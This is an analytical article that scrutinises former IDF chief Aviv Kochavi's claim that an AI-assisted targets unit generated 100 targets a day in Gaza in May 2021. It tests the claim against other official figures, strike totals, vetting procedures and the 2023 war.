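# Aviv Kochavi's claim that AI gave the Israeli army 100 targets a day

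## What Kochavi said and what he was describing

In June 2023 Aviv Kochavi, who had commanded the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) until that January, told a newspaper about a military intelligence unit that used artificial intelligence to find targets. He said that during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, the unit generated 100 new targets a day and the IDF attacked half of them. In the past, he said, the army had produced 50 targets in Gaza in a year. Journalists and researchers took up the remark after the Gaza war began in October 2023, and The Jewish Press (2024) was still quoting it in December 2024.

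Few figures on Israel's targeting systems are public. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the lack of detail to classification and to the false claims surrounding the war. Kochavi gave numbers under his own name about an operation he had commanded, which is a good reason to take him seriously. But he was also describing a unit that the army set up two months after he took charge, and its success reflected on him.

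### The shortage of targets

Kochavi was chief of staff, the highest post in the IDF, from January 2019 to January 2023, and had earlier headed the Military Intelligence Directorate. The new unit was meant to solve an old problem in Gaza, where the air force could bomb targets faster than intelligence officers could identify new ones.

A planned strike starts with a generated target, which is a place or person that an analyst or a computer system has proposed for attack but nobody has yet approved. The target then goes through vetting, the intelligence and legal checks it must pass to be approved (the IDF's Hebrew term translates as "incrimination"). Approved targets go into the target bank, which Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* describes as the list of potential strike targets in the event of a conflict. The number of targets generated may therefore differ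 from the number approved.

*'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation that the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published with the Hebrew site Local Call in November 2023, reports that the IDF struck 3,400 targets in 22 days in the operation that began in December 2008, about 1,500 in eight days in 2012, and between 5,266 and 6,231 in 51 days in 2014. That is roughly 100 to 190 a day. If the army really added only 50 targets a year, it would use up a year's worth in less than half a day. Intelligence officers who had served in these operations told the magazine that after three weeks of bombing in 2014, the air force had no targets of military value left. They also said that most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels as soon as fighting starts, which puts the most valuable targets out of reach. RUSI likewise reports that the air force used to run out of targets after a few weeks.

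This was a serious problem for Kochavi because his idea of victory depended on having targets. Hayman and Kaduri (2023) review his term in *The Changing of the Guard*, written for an Israeli security institute. Tamir Hayman sat on the General Staff for most of that term. They explain that Kochavi's multiyear plan, Tnufa ("Momentum"), started from the view that ground manoeuvre was no longer enough to win a war. The army would win by striking the enemy massively in a short time and destroying the capabilities it most relied on, especially its rockets. The army had to find these before it could strike them precisely. The plan therefore strengthened real-time intelligence that could expose targets, the air force's capacity to hit many of them accurately, and the digital links between the two.

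The Military Intelligence Directorate set up the Targets Directorate in March 2019, according to *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’*, a report by the news agency JNS on a speech Kochavi gave in November 2022. English sources also call the unit the Targeting Directorate, the Targets Center or the Targets Administrative Division. Its job was to produce targets for the IDF, especially the air force. Kochavi said the army had needed almost no new sensors for this. The unit connected the IDF's existing sensors and sources to AI.

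Its first large test in Gaza came two years later, in May 2021, when the IDF fought Hamas, which governed the territory, and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad for 11 days. The IDF called the operation Guardian of the Walls. Israel said it had used AI in the fighting, and headlines about a first "AI war" followed. Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day refers to this operation.

### The interview

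The novelist and journalist Ron Leshem interviewed Kochavi for the Israeli daily *Yedioth Ahronoth*. The English version, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, appeared on the paper's website, Ynet. The Israeli historian Adam Raz, in a footnote, dates the Hebrew text to 23 June 2023, and The Jewish Press dates the English one to 30 June. The English version may simply have followed the Hebrew a week later. The contents also fit these dates, since the interview opens by recalling an attack on a family in the settlement of Itamar 21 years earlier that month, and Kochavi talks about following a May 2023 operation from home.

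Most of the conversation is about the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, when Kochavi led a paratroop brigade into Nablus. Near the end, Leshem asks how the battlefield will change, and Kochavi cites the Targets Directorate as one example of what the IDF has already done with AI. The published text has no follow-up question about the numbers. The "Matrix" in the headline comes from a different answer, in which Kochavi compares the intelligence available to each brigade to the film.

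+972 Magazine printed its own translation of the passage five months later. Most readers know the remark through one of the two English versions, so their differences are worth comparing.

| Part of the remark | Ynet | +972 Magazine |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | "hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities" | "hundreds of officers and soldiers, and is based on AI capabilities" |
| Output in May 2021 | "once this machine was activated, it generated 100 new targets every day" | "from the moment this machine was activated, it generated 100 new targets every day" |
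| Earlier output | "in the past, we would produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year" | "there were times in Gaza when we would create 50 targets per year" |
| Share attacked | "with 50% of them being attacked" | Not in the quotation |

The "machine" that the IDF "activated" in May 2021 seems to be the whole directorate, including its several hundred people, and not a piece of software. In both versions, Kochavi introduces the directorate as a unit and calls it a machine in the next sentence. The +972 Magazine translation makes this plainer, because there the machine processes data "with the help of AI". Kochavi credited AI with a large part in the result, but he did not divide the work between the software and the staff, so writing that an AI picked 100 targets a day goes further than he did.

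He also gave a rate but no total. If the unit had kept up that rate for all 11 days, it would have generated about 1,100 targets, and the IDF would have attacked about 550 of them. But Kochavi counted from activation and did not say which day that was.

### Fifty a year

The two translations differ on the baseline. In Ynet's wording, the army ordinarily produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, which is false if a normal year brought, say, 300. In +972 Magazine's wording, there were periods when output was that low, so one or two slow years would be enough to make the claim true. This second claim is much weaker, and it makes the comparison with May 2021 less informative. A rate of 100 a day is 730 times a rate of 50 a year. In Ynet's version that is a multiple of normal output, while in +972's version Kochavi may have been comparing a very busy fortnight with the army's least productive year.

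Only the Hebrew text can settle which translation is closer, but the strike totals favour the weaker reading. The IDF hit more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in the summer of 2014, which would have taken more than a century to produce at 50 a year. Some of those targets must have come from intelligence gathered during the fighting, and some may have been old targets struck again, so a baseline of 50 is still possible. But the totals make it hard to believe that 50 a year was the normal supply of everything the IDF counted as a target.

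Both versions also compare a day of war with a year that was presumably mostly peaceful. During an operation, armed groups fire rockets and move around, and an intelligence service concentrates its people and sensors on one small territory, so target production would probably have risen in those 11 days even without AI. Kochavi gave no figure for an earlier operation, which would have been a fairer comparison.

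Kochavi had made a milder claim in the November 2022 speech, while he was still in uniform. He said the army now took "a month or two, depending on the arena" to identify as many targets as it used to identify in a year, JNS reported. That is a six- to twelvefold increase. He was speaking about all fronts, including Syria and Lebanon, and apparently about routine work, so the speech does not contradict the interview. Still, the speech's lower multiple is probably the better guide to how much difference the directorate made in an ordinary year. Other Israeli officials have given figures lower than 100 a day for the 2021 operation itself.

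His date for the unit is also imprecise. He told Leshem that the army had established it three years earlier, which would mean 2020. +972 Magazine and RUSI both give 2019, which matches the March 2019 date from the speech, and Ynet's *Seek and destroy*, an article from the first months of the Gaza war, describes the unit as four years old. The exact year matters little, but the discrepancy suggests he was speaking from memory, and 100, 50 and 50% all look like rounded numbers.

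### The half that the IDF attacked

People most often leave out the last part of the remark, partly because the +972 Magazine quotation stops before it. If the IDF attacked 50% of the new targets, then 100 a day was not the number of strikes. Kochavi did not explain what happened to the rest. Officers may have rejected them in vetting or ranked them too low to strike, or the ceasefire may have come first. Each explanation would have different implications for the quality of the unit's targets.

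The intelligence officers who told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets in 2014 said the same thing happened in 2021, after ten days. This seems to conflict with Kochavi's account of a unit giving the air force 100 new targets a day, half of which went unused. The accounts could both be true if many of the unused targets had little military value, since the officers spoke only of targets that had some. One account may also be exaggerated. The officers were anonymous, and Kochavi was praising his own reform.

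### What he left out

Kochavi did not name the Gospel, the group of IDF systems that propose buildings and other fixed sites as targets, or Lavender, the system that reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The interview is evidence that an AI-assisted target unit existed in May 2021, but it does not show which programs the unit ran, so it is not direct evidence about either system.

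Kochavi said that the machine handled data "faster and more effectively than any human", but "effectively" could refer to volume, accuracy, or both, and he did not say how often the targets it generated turned out to be wrong. He also did not say how many of the 100 were buildings, launch sites or people.

Kochavi also did not say whether the hundreds of officers and soldiers checked each target, how long they took, or who had the authority to refuse one. A source who had worked in the directorate told +972 Magazine that staff prepared targets automatically, followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into any one target, and felt that their superiors judged them by the number they generated. This is one anonymous account, and the magazine does not say whether it refers to 2021 or to the war that began in 2023. But it describes a workplace in which a daily total would be the figure that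 reached the chief of staff.

### The sceptical general and the warnings

Kochavi followed the figures with a story. About four years earlier, at workshops on how the IDF should think about war, a senior general had told him that he had heard enough and that "artificial intelligence doesn't win wars", meaning that missiles and combat platforms do. After Guardian of the Walls, Kochavi went back and asked him what he had been saying. The anecdote shows that Kochavi was citing the figures as proof that he had won an argument inside the high command. Although Hayman and Kaduri broadly favour the investment in intelligence and precision, they give the general's view some support by calling the ground forces and logistics the "Achilles' heel" of the army that Kochavi built.

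People who quote the target figures usually leave out the rest of his answer, which is much darker. He told Ynet that AI poses "extremely grave risks" and that, with so many tools already released online, it was largely too late to contain it. He called for strict regulation, control mechanisms, punishment for violations and heavy spending on education. His main fear was that AI could push people out of decision-making altogether, including decisions about their own lives, without their noticing, because it would know far more than any individual and might come to rely on its own judgement over theirs. This worried him more than robots seizing power. He also said AI could be extremely dangerous in the hands of people, organisations or countries with "low moral values".

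These worries apply directly to a unit that uses AI to propose whom and what to bomb, but Kochavi did not make the connection. His examples were what people buy, where they go and whom they spend time with, and he expected the technology to test the ideas of truth and personal freedom. He hoped designers could build checks and balances into AI itself. He thought only global cooperation would make the risks manageable, and added that the world's response to climate change was not encouraging.

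## Whether the figures fit other official accounts

Kochavi's rate allows at most 1,100 new targets, with about 550 of them attacked. That is arithmetically possible, because the IDF struck about 1,500 targets in Guardian of the Walls. New targets would have made up 37% of those struck, and the other 950 would have come from the existing target bank. But other officers and analysts generally give fewer new targets and a much smaller speed-up for the same operation than Kochavi did.

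### New targets in May 2021

The earliest detailed accounts date from 2021, before Kochavi's interview, so they cannot be based on it. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) was written by retired American officers who had visited Israel, for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which promotes military cooperation between the two countries. According to the report, the IDF began with fixed targets planned in advance and had attacked more than 600 by 13 May, three days after the fighting started. In the second half of the operation, after using up much of its pre-war list, it generated "several hundred targets of opportunity in a matter of days". The officers add that this could once have taken a year.

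*The AI game changer*, a July 2021 newspaper article by Ahronheim, gives a similar account. She writes that the IDF had gathered thousands of targets in Gaza over the previous two years and gathered hundreds more during the fighting with programs from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. She also quotes a senior officer on a new "multidisciplinary center", presumably the Targets Directorate, that was producing hundreds of targets as the fighting developed.

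"Hundreds" would be an odd way to describe 1,100 targets. However, Kochavi counted only from the moment of activation, and JINSA places the burst of new targets in the second half of the operation. If the directorate reached 100 targets a day around the sixth day, it would have generated 500 or 600 new targets, and the IDF would have attacked 250 to 300 of them. Those totals would fit both accounts from 2021 as well as Kochavi's daily rate. The timing is a guess, though, and neither account is independent of the IDF, since JINSA's task force relied heavily on IDF briefings and data, and Ahronheim on serving officers.

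### Col. Yoav's 200 targets

In February 2023, four months before Kochavi's interview, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom reports name only as Col. Yoav, spoke at a conference at Tel Aviv University. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, he said that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" during the 10-day operation, and that producing that many had at times taken almost a year. That is 20 a day, a fifth of Kochavi's rate, and about 35 times as fast as in those periods. His baseline of around 200 a year is four times Kochavi's, although he too was describing certain periods and not necessarily a normal year.

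The colonel described a tool that finds people. It starts from a group of known militants, maps their close contacts, calculates relevant features for each person, ranks the results and applies a threshold. Feedback from intelligence officers then improves the algorithm. Ynet reported the 200 as "targets for elimination", which also suggests people. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* says more broadly that Israeli intelligence used the AI tools Unit 8200 had built to create a bank of 200 new targets, so it is unclear whether the 200 came from this one tool or from all the unit's AI tools.

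According to Israel Defense's report of the talk, the tool took seconds to do a job that had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. Ynet's report put the earlier time at hundreds of hours. In either version the search became thousands of times faster, yet by the colonel's count the output of targets rose only about 35-fold. Other work must have limited the output, such as collecting intelligence, checking the results and working out where a person was. Noah Sylvia, the analyst who wrote RUSI's assessment, similarly expected commanders to want several human sources to cross-check a target before a strike, which would use up some of the time that AI had saved.

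The number 200 appears again in two later accounts. For *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2023) interviewed Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations. Mimran said that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thought that the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. Brumfiel calls this at least 50 times faster, and the multiple rises to 120 if the officers produced only 50 targets and the systems needed only 10 days. Liran Antebi, who studies military technology, told Calcalist that the IDF had revealed it produced 200 "quality targets" in 12 days in 2021, where it had once needed a full year.

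The three accounts of this number may share a single source. Antebi was citing what the IDF had disclosed, Mimran was giving an estimate, and both spoke after Col. Yoav's talk. The number also changed as people repeated it. Brumfiel, citing press reports, credits the Gospel with identifying around 200 targets in 2021, while Israel Defense treats the colonel's system as an addition to the Gospel and to another program called Alchemist. In the same article, Brumfiel also writes that about 200 of the 1,500 targets the IDF *struck* came from the Gospel. If the IDF attacked half of its new targets, as Kochavi said, the Gospel would have had to generate about 400 targets, not 200, for 200 to be struck.

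### The speed-ups compared

The table gives the main statements in order of the speed-up they imply. The last column divides the new rate by the old one.

| Source and date | What was counted | New rate | Earlier rate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, interview with Ynet, June 2023 | New targets from the whole directorate, Gaza | 100 a day | 50 a year | 730-fold |
| Mimran, in Brumfiel, December 2023 | Targets suggested by the Gospel and related systems | 200 in 10–12 days | 50–100 in 300 days, by 20 officers | 50- to 120-fold |
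| JINSA, October 2021 | Targets of opportunity found during the fighting | Several hundred in "a matter of days" | The same number in up to a year | 50- to 120-fold, if it took three to seven days |
| Col. Yoav, in The Jerusalem Post, February 2023 | New targets found with the help of Unit 8200's methods | 200 in 10 days | 200 in almost a year | About 35-fold |
| Kochavi, speech reported by JNS, November 2022 | Targets on all fronts | A former year's output in one or two months | The same output in a year | 6- to 12-fold |

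Kochavi gave both the highest and the lowest multiple, only seven months apart. The highest, from his interview, is at least six times higher than anyone else's because he gave both the highest daily rate for 2021 and the lowest yearly rate for the past. With Col. Yoav's baseline of 200 targets a year, Kochavi's 100 a day would be a 180-fold rise.

All Israel News' *Outgoing IDF chief says the IDF is ready to strike Iran* quotes Kochavi as saying in January 2023, days before he retired, that the IDF attacked 200 Islamic Jihad targets in 55 hours in August 2022, largely thanks to the new target unit. That is 87 a day, close to the 100 he later claimed, but he was counting attacks rather than new targets, and the unit had had more than a year since Guardian of the Walls to fill the target bank. He also said that the August 2022 operation came a year and a half after one that took place in November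 2019, 33 months earlier. This error is another reason not to rely heavily on figures he gave in conversation.

### What the army could do before AI

The baseline of 50 targets a year is the weakest part of the claim. The IDF struck about 136 targets a day in May 2021, within the range of 100 to 190 a day calculated from +972 Magazine's totals for the three earlier operations. In 2012, seven years before the directorate existed, the IDF hit as many targets in eight days as it did in 11 days in May 2021 with the directorate's help.

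Less than four years passed between the 2008–09 and 2012 operations. At 50 a year, the IDF would have added fewer than 200 targets in that time, but it struck 1,500 in the 2012 operation. It would have added fewer than 100 more in the less than two years before the 2014 operation, when it struck more than 5,000. Even allowing for older targets and repeat strikes, the army must have been able to produce more than 50 targets a year once a war had started.

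JINSA disagrees with these totals. Its officers write that Israel hit as many targets in 11 days in 2021 as in 50 days in 2014, but +972 Magazine's figure for 2014 is at least three and a half times its figure for 2021. Both give about 1,500 for 2021, so they must have counted 2014 differently. JINSA's officers do not explain their count, which may leave out some kinds of strike, such as those supporting the ground troops who entered Gaza in 2014. If JINSA is right, the IDF struck about 30 targets a day that year, and the directorate could be partly responsible for a fourfold rise in tempo by 2021. But the IDF would still have struck about 1,500 targets in 2014, far more than it could have accumulated by producing 50 a year.

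We don't have a figure for how many new targets the army found per day during a war before it had AI. The 2014 operation should be the best basis for an estimate. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks, but the operation went on for another month. At the average rate, there would have been more than 3,000 further strikes in that month. If analysts and ground troops found a new target for each of them, the army was already producing about 100 new targets a day without the directorate, and the rate Kochavi credited to AI was no improvement.

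A bleaker explanation is that many of these strikes had no real target. Trew (2020) interviewed two members of the Israeli air force for *How Israel is ‘bombing Gaza blind’ with old intelligence*. One of them said that the target bank ran out quickly in 2014 and that the order was then to "simply keep dropping bombs" to "make noise". Other testimonies collected by the Israeli veterans' group Breaking the Silence supported this. If so, the army did have trouble finding targets in wartime, as Kochavi claimed. The true rate in 2014 was probably between a handful and 100 targets a day, which is too wide a range to calculate a speed-up from.

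Trew's article also gives evidence about quiet years. It dates from February 2020, when the directorate was 11 months old and the bank already held thousands of targets. At 50 a year, the army would have collected about 750 between Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005 and 2020, even if it had never deleted one. The directorate may have added many in its first months, and the wars would have added others, but the airmen were describing a long-standing problem of having more targets than the staff could keep up to date.

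Official statements allow a rough estimate of the earlier rate. If the "thousands" of targets that the IDF gathered in Gaza in the two years before May 2021 means at least 2,000, as Ahronheim's account implies, then the army was adding at least 1,000 a year. Dividing that by the 6- to 12-fold improvement Kochavi described in his speech gives an earlier rate of at least 80 to 170 a year. The historian Adam Raz puts the pre-war rate at about 100 a year, and Col. Yoav's remark implies about 200 at certain times. These figures are loose, and the speech was about all fronts, but they suggest that the army typically added two to four times as many targets a year as Kochavi's 50.

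### Ways to reconcile the figures

Kochavi's 100 a day and Col. Yoav's 20 are easiest to reconcile if the two men were counting different things. The colonel spoke for Unit 8200's AI centre, and Kochavi for a directorate of several hundred people who, according to RUSI, also work from drone footage, surveillance data and open sources. The wording of both remarks supports this reading. But Brumfiel notes that Unit 8200 also built the Gospel, so if the colonel's 200 covered all of the unit's tools, most of Kochavi's 100 a day came from somewhere else. Ahronheim mentions no such larger source and credits Unit 8200's programs with the hundreds of targets that the IDF gathered during the fighting. This problem does not arise if the 200 covered only the tool for finding people, but the reports of the talk leave that unclear.

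Kochavi may also have been thinking of the directorate's best day. He told Ynet that it generated 100 new targets every day, then immediately said that it created "100 targets in a single day". The other English translation also changes from "every day" to a single day. One or two such days would fit within a total of 200 or several hundred targets. Someone speaking from memory could easily make that slip, but this reading requires disregarding the plain meaning of "every day". A daily log from May 2021 would settle the question, but the IDF has not published one.

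Alternatively, some of the new targets may have been old ones that the directorate had renewed. Trew's sources said that each target has a formal expiry date, after which analysts must find two new pieces of intelligence to vet it again. In practice, analysts often went more than a year without doing so, because there were too many targets and their superiors rewarded them for finding fresh ones. A system that could renew expired targets quickly would produce high daily totals. The army can also vet the same site repeatedly. It told Trew that it had first designated a compound in central Gaza in June 2019 and had vetted it several times before bombing it that November, killing nine members of one family. Kochavi and Col. Yoav both said "new", which counts against this explanation, but neither defined the word, and there is no public record to check the explanation against.

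The difference between fronts explains very little. Kochavi's speech covered every front, and Gaza could well have been one of the faster ones, since JINSA describes it as a small territory that Israel surrounds with sensors and constantly watches from the air. But even the fastest arena in the speech took a month, a 12-fold improvement and far below 730-fold. Ahronheim reports that the target bank for the northern front was 20 times larger in 2021 than in 2006, but this measures the stock of targets, so it is weak evidence of how fast the army produced them.

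The difference between war and peace matters much more. The American officers at JINSA describe how the fighting exposed targets. When armed groups moved or fired rockets, aircraft, drones and tanks recorded it, and the IDF turned the recordings into new targets within days. At least 600 of the attacks in their count were on launchers and launch sites, which are much easier to find once someone has fired from them. Kochavi's speech is the only statement in the table that seems to compare one period of routine work with another, and it gives by far the lowest multiple. If AI and reorganisation account for a 6- to 12-fold rise, wartime conditions would need to multiply output by a further 3 to 6 to reach Col. Yoav's figure, which is easy to believe, but by a further 60 to 120 to reach Kochavi's 730-fold rise.

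Some of the improvement must also have come from hiring. Mimran's group of 20 officers produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days without AI, which is close to the 50 a year Kochavi gave for the whole army in Gaza. The directorate had hundreds of people. At the rate of Mimran's group, 200 officers would produce 500 to 1,000 targets in the same period without AI. Many of the directorate's soldiers were probably not analysts, and some had presumably done the same work in other units before 2019. But on these numbers, extra staff could explain most or all of the improvement Kochavi claimed in his speech. He has never said how many people were producing targets before the directorate existed.

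## What was counted as a target

Software and extra staff speed up some stages of producing a target more than others, so a production rate depends on the stage at which targets are counted. A computer can propose a thousand buildings with very little work, but approving them takes trained people, and attacking them also takes aircraft and bombs. Kochavi did not say whether by "targets" he meant those proposed, approved or attacked.

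### From proposal to attack

The IDF may have satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports about a building in Gaza where Hamas may be storing rockets, but keep them in separate databases. According to Brumfiel, several AI programs gather and classify this kind of material, and the last in the chain, the Gospel, recommends targets to a human analyst. He lists drone footage, phone messages and seismic sensors among the likely inputs, though the IDF has not disclosed exactly what data the system uses. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the output as lists of buildings and other structures. The historian Adam Raz wrote in April 2026 that each proposed location comes with a probability score.

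If so, the number of proposals depends partly on where the IDF sets the cut-off. Lowering it from, say, 80% to 60% would lengthen the list without any new intelligence, and more of the entries would be wrong. The IDF has not published a cut-off for the Gospel.

The system's training data also had a known flaw in May 2021. Brumfiel reports that, according to JINSA's review of the operation, the IDF had plenty of data on what its analysts accepted as targets but had not collected data on what they rejected. A program trained this way learns little about what an ordinary civilian building looks like, so it would probably propose too many targets. Blaise Misztal of JINSA hoped that the IDF had fixed this by 2023. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which is more critical than the institute's first analysis, found no indication that the IDF corrects its models while they are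 in use.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes the next stage, vetting. An analyst must independently examine the basis for the Gospel's suggestion and decide whether the building meets the legal definition of a military objective, which includes making an effective contribution to military action. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target.

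Accounts differ on the lawyers' role. Raz says legal review happens before a target enters the target bank. In Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), Tal Mimran, the former government adviser on targeting, and his fellow academic Gal Dahan describe a "target room" where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers receive the system's recommendations. RUSI says military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. The IDF's statement lists legal considerations among the things a commander weighs before a strike, but it does not say that a lawyer reviews each target.

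Once approved, the building goes into the target bank and may stay there for years. The decision to attack it is separate, and different people make it. An operational commander decides whether to strike after an assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians, and other staff plan how and when. More than 100 people work on an air force planning project, according to Ynet's *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*, and one officer on the project said that some targets take minutes to plan and others years. The IDF also uses AI at this stage. The Japan Times (2023) describes a program called Fire Factory, which assigns already approved targets to aircraft and proposes a schedule.

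Under these rules, the Gospel cannot be solely responsible for a wrongful strike, because an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander must each make a decision after its recommendation. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist, told Brumfiel that responsibility is harder to trace in practice. If the system fails, the fault could lie with the analyst who accepted the recommendation, the programmers, or the officers who collected the training data.

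### Which stage Kochavi was counting

Kochavi's word "generated" fits the first stage, when a system has proposed a building but nobody has approved it. But he also said that the IDF attacked 50% of the new targets. If the army followed its own procedure, those targets had passed every stage, so by his account it approved at least 50 a day.

If Kochavi used "target" as the IDF now does, all 100 were probably approved. According to the IDF's statement, the Gospel cannot "select or generate targets" on its own, and only an analyst can identify one. By that definition, Kochavi's figure would exclude unchecked suggestions and count only targets that analysts had identified with the software's help. But the IDF has also used the word more loosely. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", as +972 Magazine reported.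 Kochavi spoke five months before that and a year before the IDF first published the stricter definition, so he may not have been using it.

The IDF said in its statement that it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021, against Hamas and other groups in Gaza. Some of Kochavi's 100 targets a day therefore probably began as suggestions from the Gospel.

One other published rate specifies the stage at which targets were counted. A reporter who visited the Targets Directorate in spring 2023 wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) that the unit "finds and approves around 100 targets for every 10 days of work", up from 10 before 2019. That is 10 approved targets a day, a tenth of Kochavi's rate. The reporter's figure describes ordinary work rather than war and seems to cover all fronts. The tenfold increase is within the 6- to 12-fold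 range that Kochavi gave in his 2022 speech. The old rate of one a day comes to 365 a year, which is hard to reconcile with 50 a year in Gaza unless Gaza received only about a seventh of the army's effort.

### The missing 5,000

Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, about 29 months after Guardian of the Walls. At 100 targets a day, the directorate would have generated 5,000 in 50 days and some 87,000 by the time of the attack.

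On 9 October, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met Herzi Halevi, who had succeeded Kochavi as chief of staff. According to the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea, Halevi told Netanyahu how many targets the IDF was bombing, and Netanyahu banged on the table and asked why it was not 5,000. In Raz's account, Halevi answered that the IDF did not have 5,000 approved targets. An English summary of Barnea's report, *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, says instead that the IDF lacked the intelligence for so many strikes. Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I'm not interested in targets. Take down houses, bomb with everything you have."

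The two versions also differ on how many targets the IDF had already bombed. In the English summary, Halevi says 1,500 a day, while Raz quotes him as saying 1,500 in 48 hours. Raz's version is almost certainly right, because the IDF announced on 11 October that it had struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, and at 1,500 a day it would have passed that total within two days. Even at the lower rate, the army had struck as many targets in two days as in the whole of Guardian of the Walls.

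Barnea's sources are unnamed, and there is no public record of the meeting. But Ynet reported a few weeks later that the directorate had entered the war with "several thousand" targets in Gaza, which fits a total below 5,000, especially after the first 1,500 strikes. The shortage was probably real and needs explaining if the directorate could generate 100 targets a day.

The simplest explanation is that Kochavi's rate applied only in wartime. At the peacetime rate of 10 approved targets a day that The Jerusalem Post reported, the directorate would have approved about 8,700 between the two wars. If half were in Gaza, the total there would be about 4,350, which matches both Ynet's "several thousand" and Halevi's reported answer. Half is a guess, but the targets were probably divided between Gaza and other fronts. The army's target bank for Lebanon had grown from hundreds to thousands by spring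 2023, so the directorate was spending much of its time outside Gaza.

Expiry could have reduced the number further. The airmen who spoke to Trew said that targets lapse unless analysts renew them. If each approval lasted a year and nobody renewed it, a unit approving 10 a day could hold at most 3,650 valid targets at once. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF always rechecks a target shortly before striking it, which would be a reason to keep old entries. It is therefore hard to say how many were removed.

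Slow vetting would weaken Kochavi's claim more than any other explanation, because it would mean that the machine proposed targets much faster than people could approve them. Halevi's reported wording is consistent with this, since he spoke of approved targets, but nobody has published the number of proposals that were awaiting approval. However, the IDF told The Jerusalem Post in April 2023 that it could confirm a new target in three minutes, down from 24 hours, according to a summary in Daily Alert. If that was true of most targets, there should have been no long queue.

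The army may also not have thought it needed 5,000 targets. Ynet reports that Military Intelligence had never simulated a full war against Hamas, even in exercises, and that the scale of the fighting caught the directorate off guard. A target bank of several thousand would have been ample for another operation like the one in 2021. On the available evidence, a high wartime rate and a much lower peacetime one explain most of the shortage. Kochavi's claim is consistent with the shortage only if it describes the wartime rate rather than what the directorate normally produced.

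### How the total reached 15,000

On 10 November 2023 the IDF announced that it had struck more than 15,000 targets in Gaza since the war began, as JNS reported in *IDF has struck 15,000-plus terror targets in first month of war* (2023). That is about 430 a day for 35 days, more than three times the rate of May 2021. On the third day of the war, the army reportedly had fewer than 5,000 approved targets, less than a third of the number it had struck by the fifth week.

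The IDF and its officers gave several figures for target production in early November. One figure, in The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI to quickly identify and strike new Hamas targets*, covers only the days since the ground offensive started.

| Source | What the IDF reported | New targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ynet | Average output of the Targets Directorate | About 150 |
| The Times of Israel | 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before | About 170–200 |
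| The Jerusalem Post | Targets generated and struck in real time made up 90% of those hit, out of 11,000 | About 370 |

The first two figures are consistent with Kochavi's claim, since a unit that generated 100 targets a day in 2021 might well manage 150 or 200 in a larger war two years later. They are the best support for his figure from other official statements, but they do not account for the number of strikes. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added 5,250 targets in 35 days, and the bank would have had to hold almost 10,000 at the start. Only the 90% figure comes close, because it implies about 13,000 new targets over the 35 days and 2,000 from the bank. But that rate is more than twice the output that Ynet reported at about the same time, and the officer may have been talking only about the ground offensive.

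Part of the gap may come from targets that never went through the bank. Ynet describes a sensor detecting a Hamas team preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops, and a jet striking the team within six minutes. Vetting such a target is quick because the evidence is clearly visible. A senior officer told The Times of Israel that in war "the enemy behaves differently and creates new opportunities". The IDF may also have counted repeat strikes on the same place, or targets that pilots and ground troops found without the directorate.

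Fleeting targets cannot account for the first days, though, because there was no ground offensive then. The IDF classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as "power targets", which +972 Magazine's sources say are residential towers and public buildings such as banks, universities and government offices. These are fixed sites that should go through every stage. The IDF struck nine power targets in all of Guardian of the Walls, and almost 150 times as many in these first days, which were less than half as long.

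The Gospel's share of the 15,000 is unknown. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that the target bank ran low and that the IDF used the Gospel to quickly generate hundreds more targets. At 430 strikes a day, even 900 targets would have lasted only about two days, so the system would have had to do this repeatedly.

### The dispute over vetting

Raz argues that machines could easily have produced thousands of coordinates but could not have approved them. He says the IDF had only a few dozen target officers, who could not properly vet hundreds of targets a day. He concludes that the army could reach the total only by abandoning real vetting.

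Raz's argument depends on how long proper vetting takes. If "a few dozen" means 40 officers working 12 hours a day, they have 480 hours in total, or about 67 minutes for each of 430 targets, and more if some of the targets were already in the bank. At the old pace of 24 hours per target, if that meant working time, the same officers could approve only 20 a day. At the new pace of three minutes, two of them could handle all 430. The staffing figure alone therefore does not prove Raz's conclusion, but it does show that the IDF must have been vetting targets far faster than before, and the IDF agrees that it was. They disagree about whether the software did the work that the officers no longer had time for.

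People who worked in the system give Raz some support. The former member of the directorate described working from a checklist and being judged on quantity. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looks over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source said that under the general directive "Collateral Damage 5", staff were allowed to attack every target where they expected five or fewer civilian deaths. That account contradicts the IDF, which says its procedures forbid strikes by category and require a separate assessment each time.

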